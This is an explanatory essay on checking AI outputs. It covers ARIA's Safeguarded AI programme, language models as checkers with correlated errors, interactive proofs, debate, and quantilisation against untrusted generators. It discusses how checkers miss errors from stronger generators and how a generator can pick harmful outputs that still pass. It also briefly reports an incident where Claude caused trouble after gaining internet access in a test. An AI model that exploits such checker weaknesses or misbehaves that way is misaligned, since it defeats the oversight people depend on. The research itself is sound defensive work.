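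Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered an objection like this. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can examine them. If nobody can model a situation well enough to verify an AI's safety, they say, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

Moving the problem helps when the new problem is easier. In the tank example, the safety of an unpredictable AI came to depend on a gauge, a pump and customers' peak hourly water use, all of which a water company can measure. For a chatbot, the world model would have to describe how each reader might act on each reply, which is no easier than judging the chatbot directly. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about some uses of AI and wrong about others.

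Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. But to cause harm, an AI needs to predict the result of only one plan, while the checker's model has to cover every plan the AI might submit. People may also be unable to read the AI's model of the world.

Ammann's reply gives an example of a model that works well without supporting a certificate. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part was modelling how the soft rubber on the bat meets the ball, and three imaginary springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proven a limit on the error of those springs, so a good record in play would not certify any particular shot.

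The tank's guarantee holds only while demand stays in its range, and the run-time monitor checks whether it does. A critic later asked why anyone would plan for monitoring if they believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, so the objection is fair against anyone who presents a conditional certificate as a guarantee about the world.

The same critic called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Defenders answered that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA was paying for projects that would test it.

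### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research agency, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. According to Ammann, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its outputs before they take effect.

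The first big change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. It moved the £18 million to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the same abilities without the programme's help.

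The programme then moved away from physical systems. ARIA reports on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it dropped a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical processes, though existing projects will run to completion. The programme had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a checked interface instead of an open chat window. ARIA says rapid progress disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

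Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme's work on the physical world has so far been mostly groundwork. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for certified AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The models are a necessary first step towards a certificate that a plan will deliver drugs on time, but ARIA reports no such certificate yet.

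The programme's central product is an open-source set of tools with which many AI agents could build models, specifications and proofs together. Ammann wants the tools to handle systems that combine software with physical motion, chance and neural networks. People would still audit the specifications and assumptions, with the tools helping to find counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme also funds research on how to include the people affected in decisions about acceptable risk. For the tank, those decisions would include how often customers should expect to run short of water, which measurement can't settle.

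A new competition, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to verify or attack security-critical software. In Keystone, one of the funded projects, Donaldson and his colleagues plan to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. A fault in that software could interrupt the service or let one user's data reach another. Donaldson likes this target partly because its specification is unusually clean. A language model calculates its next word by a precise mathematical function, so the team can try to prove that the fast software computes the same function.

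Keystone avoids most of the difficulties in Dickson's critique, because a proof about a calculation doesn't require a model of viruses or customers. Most of the programme's new work avoids them too. ARIA moved away from physical systems because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that certifying those systems is impossible. But it will delay the demonstration the critics asked for. Ammann has yet to decide whether progress will justify another round of funding for applications before the programme ends in late 2027.

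## Language models as slow checkers

ARIA's programme has turned towards software that can be specified exactly, but many constraints can't be. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write patients' take-home letters, and requires each letter to explain when the patient should come back, in words the patient will understand. No ordinary program can test for that, because nobody has an exact definition of what a patient will understand. A language model can at least read the letter and give a verdict, which is why Fischer counted it as a usable checker despite its slowness.

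### How a model reaches a verdict

The model receives the rule and the letter as text and is told to decide whether the letter follows the rule. It writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. For example, it might note that the letter tells the patient to return if she becomes "febrile", that many patients don't know the word, and that the letter therefore fails. An ordinary program then reads the verdict and holds the letter back.

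A language model's written reasoning isn't a proof, because its verdict doesn't have to follow from that reasoning. Lean's kernel, by contrast, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what models write when they check answers to maths and reasoning problems. Often the model solves the problem itself and compares the two answers. This loses the advantage that checking has over generating, and it causes wrong rejections. When models rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their write-ups contained a mistake in the model's own solution.

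Checking a candidate answer first can also help a model solve a problem. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) ask the model to check a candidate before it looks for the right answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents is the tempting answer. If the candidate is $1 for the ball, the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, so the model has to write down both conditions to check it. In their tests this improved accuracy even when the candidate was random, and the model wrote about 20–50% more text.

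People can also run several checks by asking one model repeatedly, asking different models, or asking about one rule at a time. They then combine the verdicts, for example by taking a majority vote or requiring every check to accept. Anthropic required every human checker to accept when it reviewed bugs that an AI agent had reported. Three experts spent an average of an hour on each bug, and the team dropped a bug if any of them was unsure about it.

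### What the slowness costs

A program can check the nurses' rota in a fraction of a second for almost no money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models each make about 5,000 judgments on how well pieces of writing met written criteria. The total cost ranged from about $1.80 for the cheapest model to about $20 for the most expensive, or less than half a cent per judgment. The runs took between 14 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes, with many requests running at once.

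They also tried Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. It made the same judgments for six cents in 29 seconds. In 27 comparisons with the language models, it was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four, so written reasoning may not be worth its price for simple criteria.

Harder checks cost far more. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find a software vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars.

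Whether a check is worth its price depends on what a bad output would cost. Suppose 1% of the hospital's letters are bad and the checker catches 90% of those. If a bad letter leads to $500 of extra treatment on average, each check saves about $4.50, far more than the half cent it costs. At the same rates, a $2,000 check would pay for itself only if a bad output cost more than about $220,000. That price could make sense for a bank's login system, but not for a letter.

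A language model is also too slow for some shields. The shield on the water tank has most of an hour to approve a pump setting, so it could wait for the model's answer, but a shield on a car's brakes could not.

### How many bad outputs get through

If 100 of 10,000 letters are bad, a checker that catches 90% of the bad letters and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones will accept 10 bad letters and 9,405 good ones. About 0.1% of the accepted letters are then bad. The checker will also reject 585 letters, 495 of them good. Staff who read the rejected letters would find nothing wrong with about five out of six, and might stop reading carefully.

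In general, if a share $b$ of outputs is bad, and the checker misses a share $m$ of the bad ones and rejects a share $a$ of the good ones, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

$$\frac{bm}{bm+(1-b)(1-a)}.$$

A sound checker has $m=0$, so none of the letters it accepts are bad, whatever the generator does. With any other checker, the share of accepted letters that are bad depends on the generator. If half of the letters were bad instead of 1%, the same checker would accept 500 bad letters and 4,750 good ones, so 9.5% of the accepted letters would be bad. The 0.1% figure therefore applies to this checker with this generator, and it assumes that the generator doesn't target the checker's weak points.

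Several checks can do better than one if their mistakes are independent. Three checks would then all miss the same bad letter with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. But if half of each check's misses have a cause that all three share, such as an unclear phrase that every model classifies as clear, about 5% of the bad letters get past all three, and adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't stop them. The table shows the results for the 10,000 letters, assuming that false alarms are independent throughout.

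| Checks | Bad letters accepted (of 100) | Good letters rejected (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 495 |
| Three independent checks, majority vote | 2.8 | 72 |
| Three independent checks, all must accept | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Three checks that share half their misses, all must accept | 5 | 1,412 |

When the checkers tend to miss the same bad letters, the hospital pays three times as much and rejects almost three times as many good letters, but only halves the number of bad ones that get through.

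People also have to measure the 90%, for instance by mixing letters with known faults into the stream. If the checker catches all of 300 such letters, its miss rate on letters of that kind is probably below 1%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the hospital would need the checker to catch about 3,000 without a miss. Neither figure covers faults that nobody thought to plant.

### Models often make the same mistake

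Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

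A common remedy is to use a checker from a different company. On the larger set, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement between two models' wrong answers, and sharing a base design added about 8. Both effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

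If the checker has the same misconception as the generator, it marks the generator's wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company.

Those models are old now, but the pattern has persisted. In tests run in autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch took the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, and examined the language models' verdicts on them. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The agreement is surprising because Jev and the language models work so differently, and it held when they asked for more reasoning or used more expensive models.

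*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports something similar for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The same results look better for a checker that may decline to answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so people who acted only on unanimous answers would have acted on a wrong one for at most 1.6% of the questions, though they would have had no answer whenever a single model dissented. The models were still all wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If each model were independently wrong 30% of the time, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

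Checks are most likely to fail separately when they are of different kinds. A program that compares each dose in the letter with the patient's record, a model that reads for clarity, and a nurse who reads a sample will each have different weaknesses.

### When the generator is stronger than the checker

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both generator and checker. The problems all had known answers and came from mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). The researchers had each model try each problem 64 times and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The checkers saw a balanced sample of right and wrong solutions without the answer key.

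Checkers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits with their habit of solving the problem themselves. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong solutions.

Checkers caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradicted themselves or made mistakes that were easy to see. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution read well.

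A check that catches only 17% of bad outputs is nearly useless. In the hospital example, it would let through 83 of the 100 bad letters, and 0.87% of the accepted letters would be bad, compared with 1% if nobody checked.

A stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes, so the share of outputs with undetected errors could rise or fall. Suppose a weak generator is wrong 20% of the time and the checker catches 68% of its errors, while a strong generator is wrong 5% of the time and the checker catches 17%. Undetected errors then appear in 6.4% of the weak generator's outputs and 4.2% of the strong one's. The strong generator makes three-quarters fewer errors, but only about a third fewer reach the user.

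On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a checker rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems. Using a better problem-solver as the checker helped much less on hard problems. Checkers levelled off at about 65% accuracy on hard mathematics problems, where guessing would score 50%, and did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems.

All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The relationship between the checker's strength and that of the model it checks probably still holds, since Zhou and colleagues found the same trends in reasoning models and in a much larger model. This is awkward for safety because people would like to use a modest model that they have reason to trust to check a powerful one that they don't, and checkers did worst in that pairing.

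### Twenty-one known bugs

The difficulty of the checker's task also depends on what people tell it to look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests this on logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Logic bugs often cause no crash. For example, a fuzz test that detects only crashes would miss the bug in a sorting program that drops repeated numbers.

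Help Net Security reports that the researchers collected 21 bugs made public between 2016 and 2026 in four projects, including the database SQLite and a library that decodes images. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. An exact program did the scoring, counting a submission if the old and repaired versions gave different results on it.

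The informal proofs mentioned earlier were one method, in which a step that the model can't justify may reveal a bug. They found eight of the 21 bugs from the code alone and all 21 once the researchers stated the rule that each bug broke. In another method, code review, the model explored the code and tested suspected bugs, finding 11 without the rules and 20 with them.

Two more specialised methods did much worse. Fuzzing with the model's help found no bugs without the rule and one with it. Symbolic execution, which uses a tool to work out which inputs would lead a program down each path, also found none without the rule. With the rule, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.

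It makes sense that the proofs gained most from the rule, because a model that guesses the wrong goal can prove it and miss the bug. When the model has the right goal, its proof has to address every step relevant to that goal.

People who can't write a formal specification should still write the rules in words, as specifically as they can. If the question is "Is this letter safe?", the model has to work out what a safe letter needs. A better question is "Does the letter give a dose and a unit for every drug in the patient's record?", which spells out what to check.

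But the jump from eight to 21 probably overstates how much this would help. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke and supplied that rule. Someone writing rules for a new program doesn't know which rules it breaks and may leave out one that it does.

The models may also have scored higher because they remembered some of the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Nine bugs were unknown to every model. Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version, found 15 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code without the rules, including five of those nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 and none of the nine. Models seem to be getting better at working out the rules, even if the test somewhat overstates their ability.

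The test provides little information about false alarms because it doesn't penalize wrong submissions. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's earlier results with Mythos, and mentions independent tests in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that was already fixed.

According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and outside security firms confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 they reviewed. The reviewed reports were probably among the more promising, so the rate for the other roughly 21,000 could be much lower.

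Mythos was worse at judging how serious a bug was. It rated eight of the published bugs critical, and only one kept that rating after review. In one case an attacker could exploit the bug only with a privileged credential that outsiders don't have. The code alone doesn't show who holds such credentials. A model that checks an output without a description of its surroundings lacks the same information as a formal checker without a world model.

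A slow checker can also be worth running on a fast one. The prose proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs, much like the packet filters in Necula and Lee's example, can safely run inside the operating system. The verifier has to decide quickly each time, but a language model can spend days on the verifier's code, and the repairs carry over to every later decision.

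### Written rules and prose proofs

Rao and Callison-Burch tested something closer to checking an output against a written policy. One of their datasets, from the benchmark HealthBench, pairs chatbots' replies to health questions with a checklist of behaviours each reply should show. Another pairs students' chemistry answers with a marking checklist. On these yes-or-no criteria, the three language models agreed with the human verdict 70–80% of the time.

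Part of that gap comes from people disagreeing with each other, since the human verdict on a health reply is the majority view of several raters. But a policy usually has many rules, and errors compound. If a model wrongly fails a reply on one rule in five, and the errors are independent, a reply that follows all ten rules of a policy passes about 11% of the time. The hospital would then have to either discard most of its good letters or stop requiring a pass on every rule, which would let through more bad ones.

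On criteria with several grades, such as essay quality, the language models usually gave lower marks than people did. The models also agreed with each other more than with the human raters, so agreement among a panel of models is weaker evidence than it looks.

In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for every case where Claude had caused trouble after getting internet access during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A checker can judge everything it reads correctly and still miss a violation in a file it was never given.

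Prose proofs are harder to grade than the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study, which counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A proof of a true theorem can still contain a false step, and a model may repair that step as it reads. This could easily happen, since in Bastounis and colleagues' example GPT-6 Astra turned a proof with the wrong factors into a valid one. A checker that silently made such a repair would approve a proof that is wrong as written.

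OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October because of a sign error, which shows that wrong steps like this can go unnoticed until publication. Strong generators also write proofs with one early mistake and consistent reasoning after it, the kind weaker models find hardest to fault. For now, a model's approval of a prose proof seems most useful for deciding which proofs to send to an expert or translate into Lean.

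### Having the model write a program instead

A language model can write a small program to judge outputs instead of judging each one itself. People can read the program once and run it on every later output. For the rule about doses, the program might look up each drug in the patient's record and confirm that the letter contains its name, a number and a unit. It would run in milliseconds and apply the same test to every letter.

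*AutoPyVerifier* automates this with its search for a small set of checks that agrees with labelled outputs. A language model proposes several sets, and the system then improves them in rounds:

1. It picks a promising set, using a score that rewards accuracy, favours sets it has tried less often and penalises large ones.
2. A language model looks at examples that the set judged wrongly and describes the loopholes and the checks that are too strict.
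3. Another call to the model writes up to three revised sets.
4. The system tests the revised sets on the labelled outputs and goes back to step 1.

After 20 rounds, the sets contained between one and six checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who built the system, measured the sets with the F1 score, which is 100 if a set accepts all the good outputs and no bad ones, and falls with either kind of error. On a benchmark where models have to call software functions correctly, the score rose from 30.1 to 85.1 for GPT-5.4's checks and from 55.6 to 96.4 for those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On competition mathematics, the score for GPT-5.4's checks rose from 38.8 to 80.1.

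These are the best runs, after tuning on the labelled outputs, so they overstate how well the method works. A better test is to apply the same checks to outputs from a different generator. On function calling, Gemini's checks still scored 74.3, but GPT-5.4's fell to 49.7, no better than before the search. The search had apparently fitted GPT-5.4's checks to patterns in one generator's outputs as well as to the rules of the task.

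F1 is also the wrong target for safety because it counts a wrong rejection as heavily as a false pass. A hospital could change the score so that the search gives up some good letters to keep out bad ones.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave a model the finished checks as a tool, and its accuracy on the tasks rose by up to 17 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of checker seems sensible for the letters as well. A program would check doses, phone numbers and dates, and the language model would check only the rest, such as whether the patient will understand the letter.

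### Questioning a stronger prover

A weak checker can do better if it can ask questions. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s under the name interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker with modest computing power, and the checker makes random choices that the prover can't predict.

Suppose a prover claims that two computer networks are laid out differently, meaning that no renaming of the computers would turn one into the other. In one network, six computers form a single ring, and in the other they form two separate rings of three. Every computer has two cables in both networks, so counting cables doesn't tell them apart. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles the computers' names and asks the prover which network it picked. The prover can answer correctly every time by following the cables. If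 the networks were the same, the shuffled version wouldn't reveal which one was picked, and the prover could only guess. A guessing prover would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

Anyone can tell these two small networks apart, but no known certificate always lets a checker quickly confirm that two large networks differ. A checker that can ask questions doesn't need such a certificate.

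*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires completeness and soundness only with high probability. Completeness means that some prover can nearly always get a true claim accepted, and soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. Repeating the questions makes that probability as small as people like. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls for this kind of upper limit on how often false claims are accepted.

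In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a question has an interactive proof exactly when it is in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes "is this panel safe?", which may have no short certificate. The main idea of Shamir's proof, the sum-check protocol, works on a small panel.

Take the panel from the Lean proof, where valve A needs switches 1 and 2 up, and valve B needs switch 1 down and switch 3 up. With 1 for up and 0 for down, both valves are open exactly when

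$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2(1-x_1)x_3$$

equals 1. The panel is safe if $g$ adds up to 0 over all eight settings. With 60 switches the checker couldn't do that sum, but a powerful prover could. The checker takes advantage of the fact that $g$ is a formula, so it accepts any number and not just 0 and 1.

1. The prover puts $t$ in place of $x_1$, adds up $g$ over the settings of the other switches, and sends the result, $t-t^2$. The checker confirms that the values at $t=0$ and $t=1$ add up to 0, as the prover claimed.
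2. The checker picks a random number, say 5. The formula gives 5 − 25 = −20. The prover now has to justify −20, so it fixes $x_1$ at 5, puts $t$ in place of $x_2$, and sends $-20t$. The values at 0 and 1 add up to −20.
3. The checker picks 3, which gives −60. The prover sends $-60t$ for the last switch, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to −60.
4. The checker picks 7, which gives −420. It then works out $g(5,3,7)=5\times3\times(-4)\times7=-420$ for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

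Now suppose valve B opens whenever switch 3 is up, so the panel is dangerous when all three switches are up. The sum is 1, and the true formula in the first step is $t$. A prover that still claims 0 has to send a different formula, such as $t-t^2$. When the checker picks 5, the false formula gives −20, but the true value is 5. The prover then has to defend a false number in every later step, and in the last step the checker computes the true value itself.

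A lying prover goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick a number where the true and false formulas agree. Two different formulas whose highest power is $t^{10}$ agree at no more than ten numbers. If the checker picks from a billion numbers in each of 60 steps, a lie goes undetected less than once in a million attempts. The checker does about 60 small sums instead of checking $2^{60}$ settings.

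The theorem assumes that the question is stated exactly, so it doesn't cover the hospital's letters. It also assumes that the prover is powerful enough, and for a panel with complicated wiring the prover may need more computing power than anyone has. Finally, it assumes that the prover can't see the checker's random numbers in advance.

Shu and colleagues tested whether language models can act as the prover. They built 100 tasks from 15 kinds of problem, each with a checking program, and gave them to ten models with access to tools. In 36 tasks the model had to submit a single certificate, in 40 it had to answer a series of questions, and in 24 it had to satisfy an existing tool such as Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 tasks on average over three runs, including 21 of the 40 question-and-answer tasks. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41, including nine of the question-and-answer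 tasks.

Many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Shu and colleagues analysed failed question-and-answer runs and found practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the tools, in 44% of Sol's and 58% of Terra's.

Every claim in these tasks was true, so the experiment measured how often a capable prover gets a true claim accepted. It didn't test whether a false claim could pass, but the mathematics of the protocols limits the probability of that to at most about one in eight million. Using present models therefore reduces the method's completeness but not its soundness.

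Repetition works here because the checker's coin tosses are independent. Asking a language model the same question 20 times doesn't guarantee independent errors, because its mistakes come largely from its training and recur each time.

### Two models arguing before a judge

Debate is an attempt to extend this idea to questions without an exact statement. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes debate as a structured dialogue between two agents that helps a judge evaluate claims. The paper distinguishes it from critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in a solution, and from prover-verifier games, in which a capable model must produce solutions that a weaker one can verify.

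Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for the intermediate result halfway through. If they agree, the dispute lies in the second half. Otherwise, it lies in the first. Each question halves the part in dispute, so after 20 questions a single step remains, which the judge can check by hand.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether White can force a win from a chess position can watch two perfect players play it out and see whether White wins.

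The theorem assumes that the debaters oppose each other, that each finds the best move, and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. For the hospital's letter, one model might defend the letter while the other points to the word "febrile". The judge then only has to decide whether patients know that word, which is much easier than deciding whether the whole letter is clear. But a letter can be confusing because of how its parts fit together, and then the critic may have no single word to point to.

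Evidence from real models is more limited. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a 2024 prover-verifier game experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which models trained to convince a weaker checker produced reasoning that people found easier to check. This supports the hope that a strong model can learn to explain itself to a weak one, at least when training rewards honest explanations.

Correlated errors are a bigger threat to debate than to interactive proofs, because an honest opponent protects the judge only by objecting to false claims. If both debaters learned from similar data and mistakenly believe that patients know the word "febrile", neither objects and the judge never hears the claim challenged.

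## What the generator can still choose

Many outputs can pass the same check, and the generator picks which of them people receive, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

Suppose a billion rotas meet every rule in the hospital's specification. A thousand of them leave the two least experienced nurses alone in intensive care on the busiest night of the year, which nobody thought to forbid. A passing rota picked at random has a one in a million chance of being one of those thousand. A generator that prefers them will return one every time, and its certificate will be just as valid as the one for a rota picked at random.

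If its developers trained it to keep wages down, even a generator that isn't hostile may favour rotas that rely on new nurses, because they earn less.

Drawing a rota at random helps only if the draw comes from a source the generator doesn't control. If the generator supplies the thousand rotas to draw from, it could submit only harmful ones.

### Sampling instead of maximising

A purely random rota may be safe but mediocre. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise she called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way to formalise satisficing. Quantilisation starts from a reference distribution, which gives each possible output a probability, such as the probability that an experienced human planner would write that rota. A maximiser returns the highest-scoring output, whereas a quantiliser ranks the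 reference outputs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of output $a$ under the reference distribution, and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops everything outside the top fraction, which has a total probability of $q$, and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Scaling up means dividing by $q$, so for every output

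$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that output $a$ would do, which is never negative. Multiplying by $h(a)$ and adding up over all outputs gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the reference. If the reference returns a harmful rota one time in a million, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ does so at most one time in ten thousand. If the reference gives all billion rotas the same probability, the worst case is that all thousand harmful ones are among the ten million in the top 1%.

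This bound holds even if nobody knows which rotas are harmful or why. Taylor also showed that no strategy that limits harm with the same cap can have a higher average score than a quantiliser, because a quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

The same reasoning covers two simpler procedures:

- **Taking the best of $N$ draws from the reference.** An output can win only if it comes up, and $N$ draws make that at most $N$ times as likely as one draw. The best of 100 is therefore at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as a single draw, even if a hostile model assigns the scores.
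- **Drawing until something passes the check.** If one in 100 of the planners' rotas passes, an accepted rota is at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as an ordinary one.

These procedures get their safety from the reference, so they help less with problems that the reference rarely solves. If human planners wrote a passing rota only once in a million attempts, the bound for an accepted rota would rise from one in a million to 1, which guarantees nothing. People want powerful AI systems partly for problems of this kind, such as designing a drug that no human chemist would have thought of.

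Others have proposed adding randomly chosen constraints to the specification, so that the harmful outputs are unlikely to meet them.

### Where the guarantee runs out

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but a model that imitated one planner perfectly might produce the same rota nearly every time, and the top 1% of its outputs would then be that rota too. A distribution over many planners would give the quantiliser more to choose from. People also have to run the draw themselves, since an untrusted generator could falsely claim to have drawn at random.

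The bound counts only harm, so benefits can't offset it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a guarantee about an output's total value also needs an upper limit on any benefit that the score leaves out. Suppose half of the planners' rotas have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, for an average of zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantiliser with $q=0.5$ returns only harmful rotas, and the average falls to −10.

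Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster takes three bad decisions in a row, and the reference makes each of them one time in 100, so the disaster has a one in a million chance. If a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ makes each decision separately, all three bad decisions can become certain, which makes the disaster certain. If it instead drew one complete three-step plan, the chance of disaster would be at most one in ten thousand. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

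Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car, making a robot hop and playing pinball. In each, the score given to the agent measured only part of the true objective. Agents that learned to maximise the score did well on it but badly on the true objective, and the quantilisers beat them on all three tasks. But agents that imitated the human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilisers at driving and pinball. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only at hopping, with $q=0.01$. Carey's guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help.

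### When the harm lies in what a plan leaves out

The rate of one harmful rota in a million is an assumption, and it is far too low for some kinds of harm. In the LessWrong discussion of untrusted optimisers, a commenter objected that plans often do harm through what they omit. For example, a plan for a cancer research project might include a database but never mention setting a password for it. The plan doesn't look suspicious and may well lead to a cure, but anyone on the internet can copy the data. Precautions are easy to leave out and often are, so plans like this could make up a large share of those that pass.

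If 40% of the reference plans omit the password, a random draw is unsafe 40% of the time. The bound for $q=0.01$ is then 40, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A little selection also adds more risk when harmful plans are common. If one plan in a million is harmful, a generator that returns the worse of two random plans raises the risk to two in a million. If half of the plans are harmful, the same generator raises it from 50% to 75%.

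A defender of random selection answered that it still removes the most dangerous part of the problem, a highly capable system searching for harmful outputs. People are better at guarding against the remaining risks, accidents and human attackers. For example, they can run the AI on a computer with no internet connection and carry out its plan on another. He also expected elaborate sabotage, such as a back door that works only through an obscure compiler bug, to be very rare among the valid ways to write a program.

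The commenter replied that people have already connected language models to the internet, so nobody should count on such precautions. The defender agreed that his proposal didn't solve that problem.

His answer works for harm that takes elaborate design, because random selection makes that unlikely. It doesn't work for the missing password, but a specification can cover that case, because once someone has thought of the password, a program can easily check that every plan sets one. The remaining danger is a missing precaution that none of the recipients know about. Another commenter imagined giving a nuclear power plant to James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, without telling him about radioactivity. Choosing at random among reactor designs wouldn't have helped him.

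### The best of $N$ by an imperfect score

When no exact checker exists, people often generate many outputs, have a model score each one, and keep the highest-scoring one. How much this helps depends on how closely the scores track true quality.

Suppose both quality and score follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. An output's quality $G$ then splits into a part that its score $P$ reflects and a part $Z$ that is independent of the score:

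$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

Choosing the highest $P$ has no effect on $Z$, which still averages 0. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)].$$

A perfect score has $\rho=1$, so an imperfect score achieves exactly $\rho$ times the perfect score's gain. With 4,096 candidates, selecting with a perfect score yields an output about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and selecting with a score of $\rho=0.5$ yields one about 1.8 above. In a September 2026 simulation with these values, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the imperfect score achieved 50.2% of the perfect score's gain.

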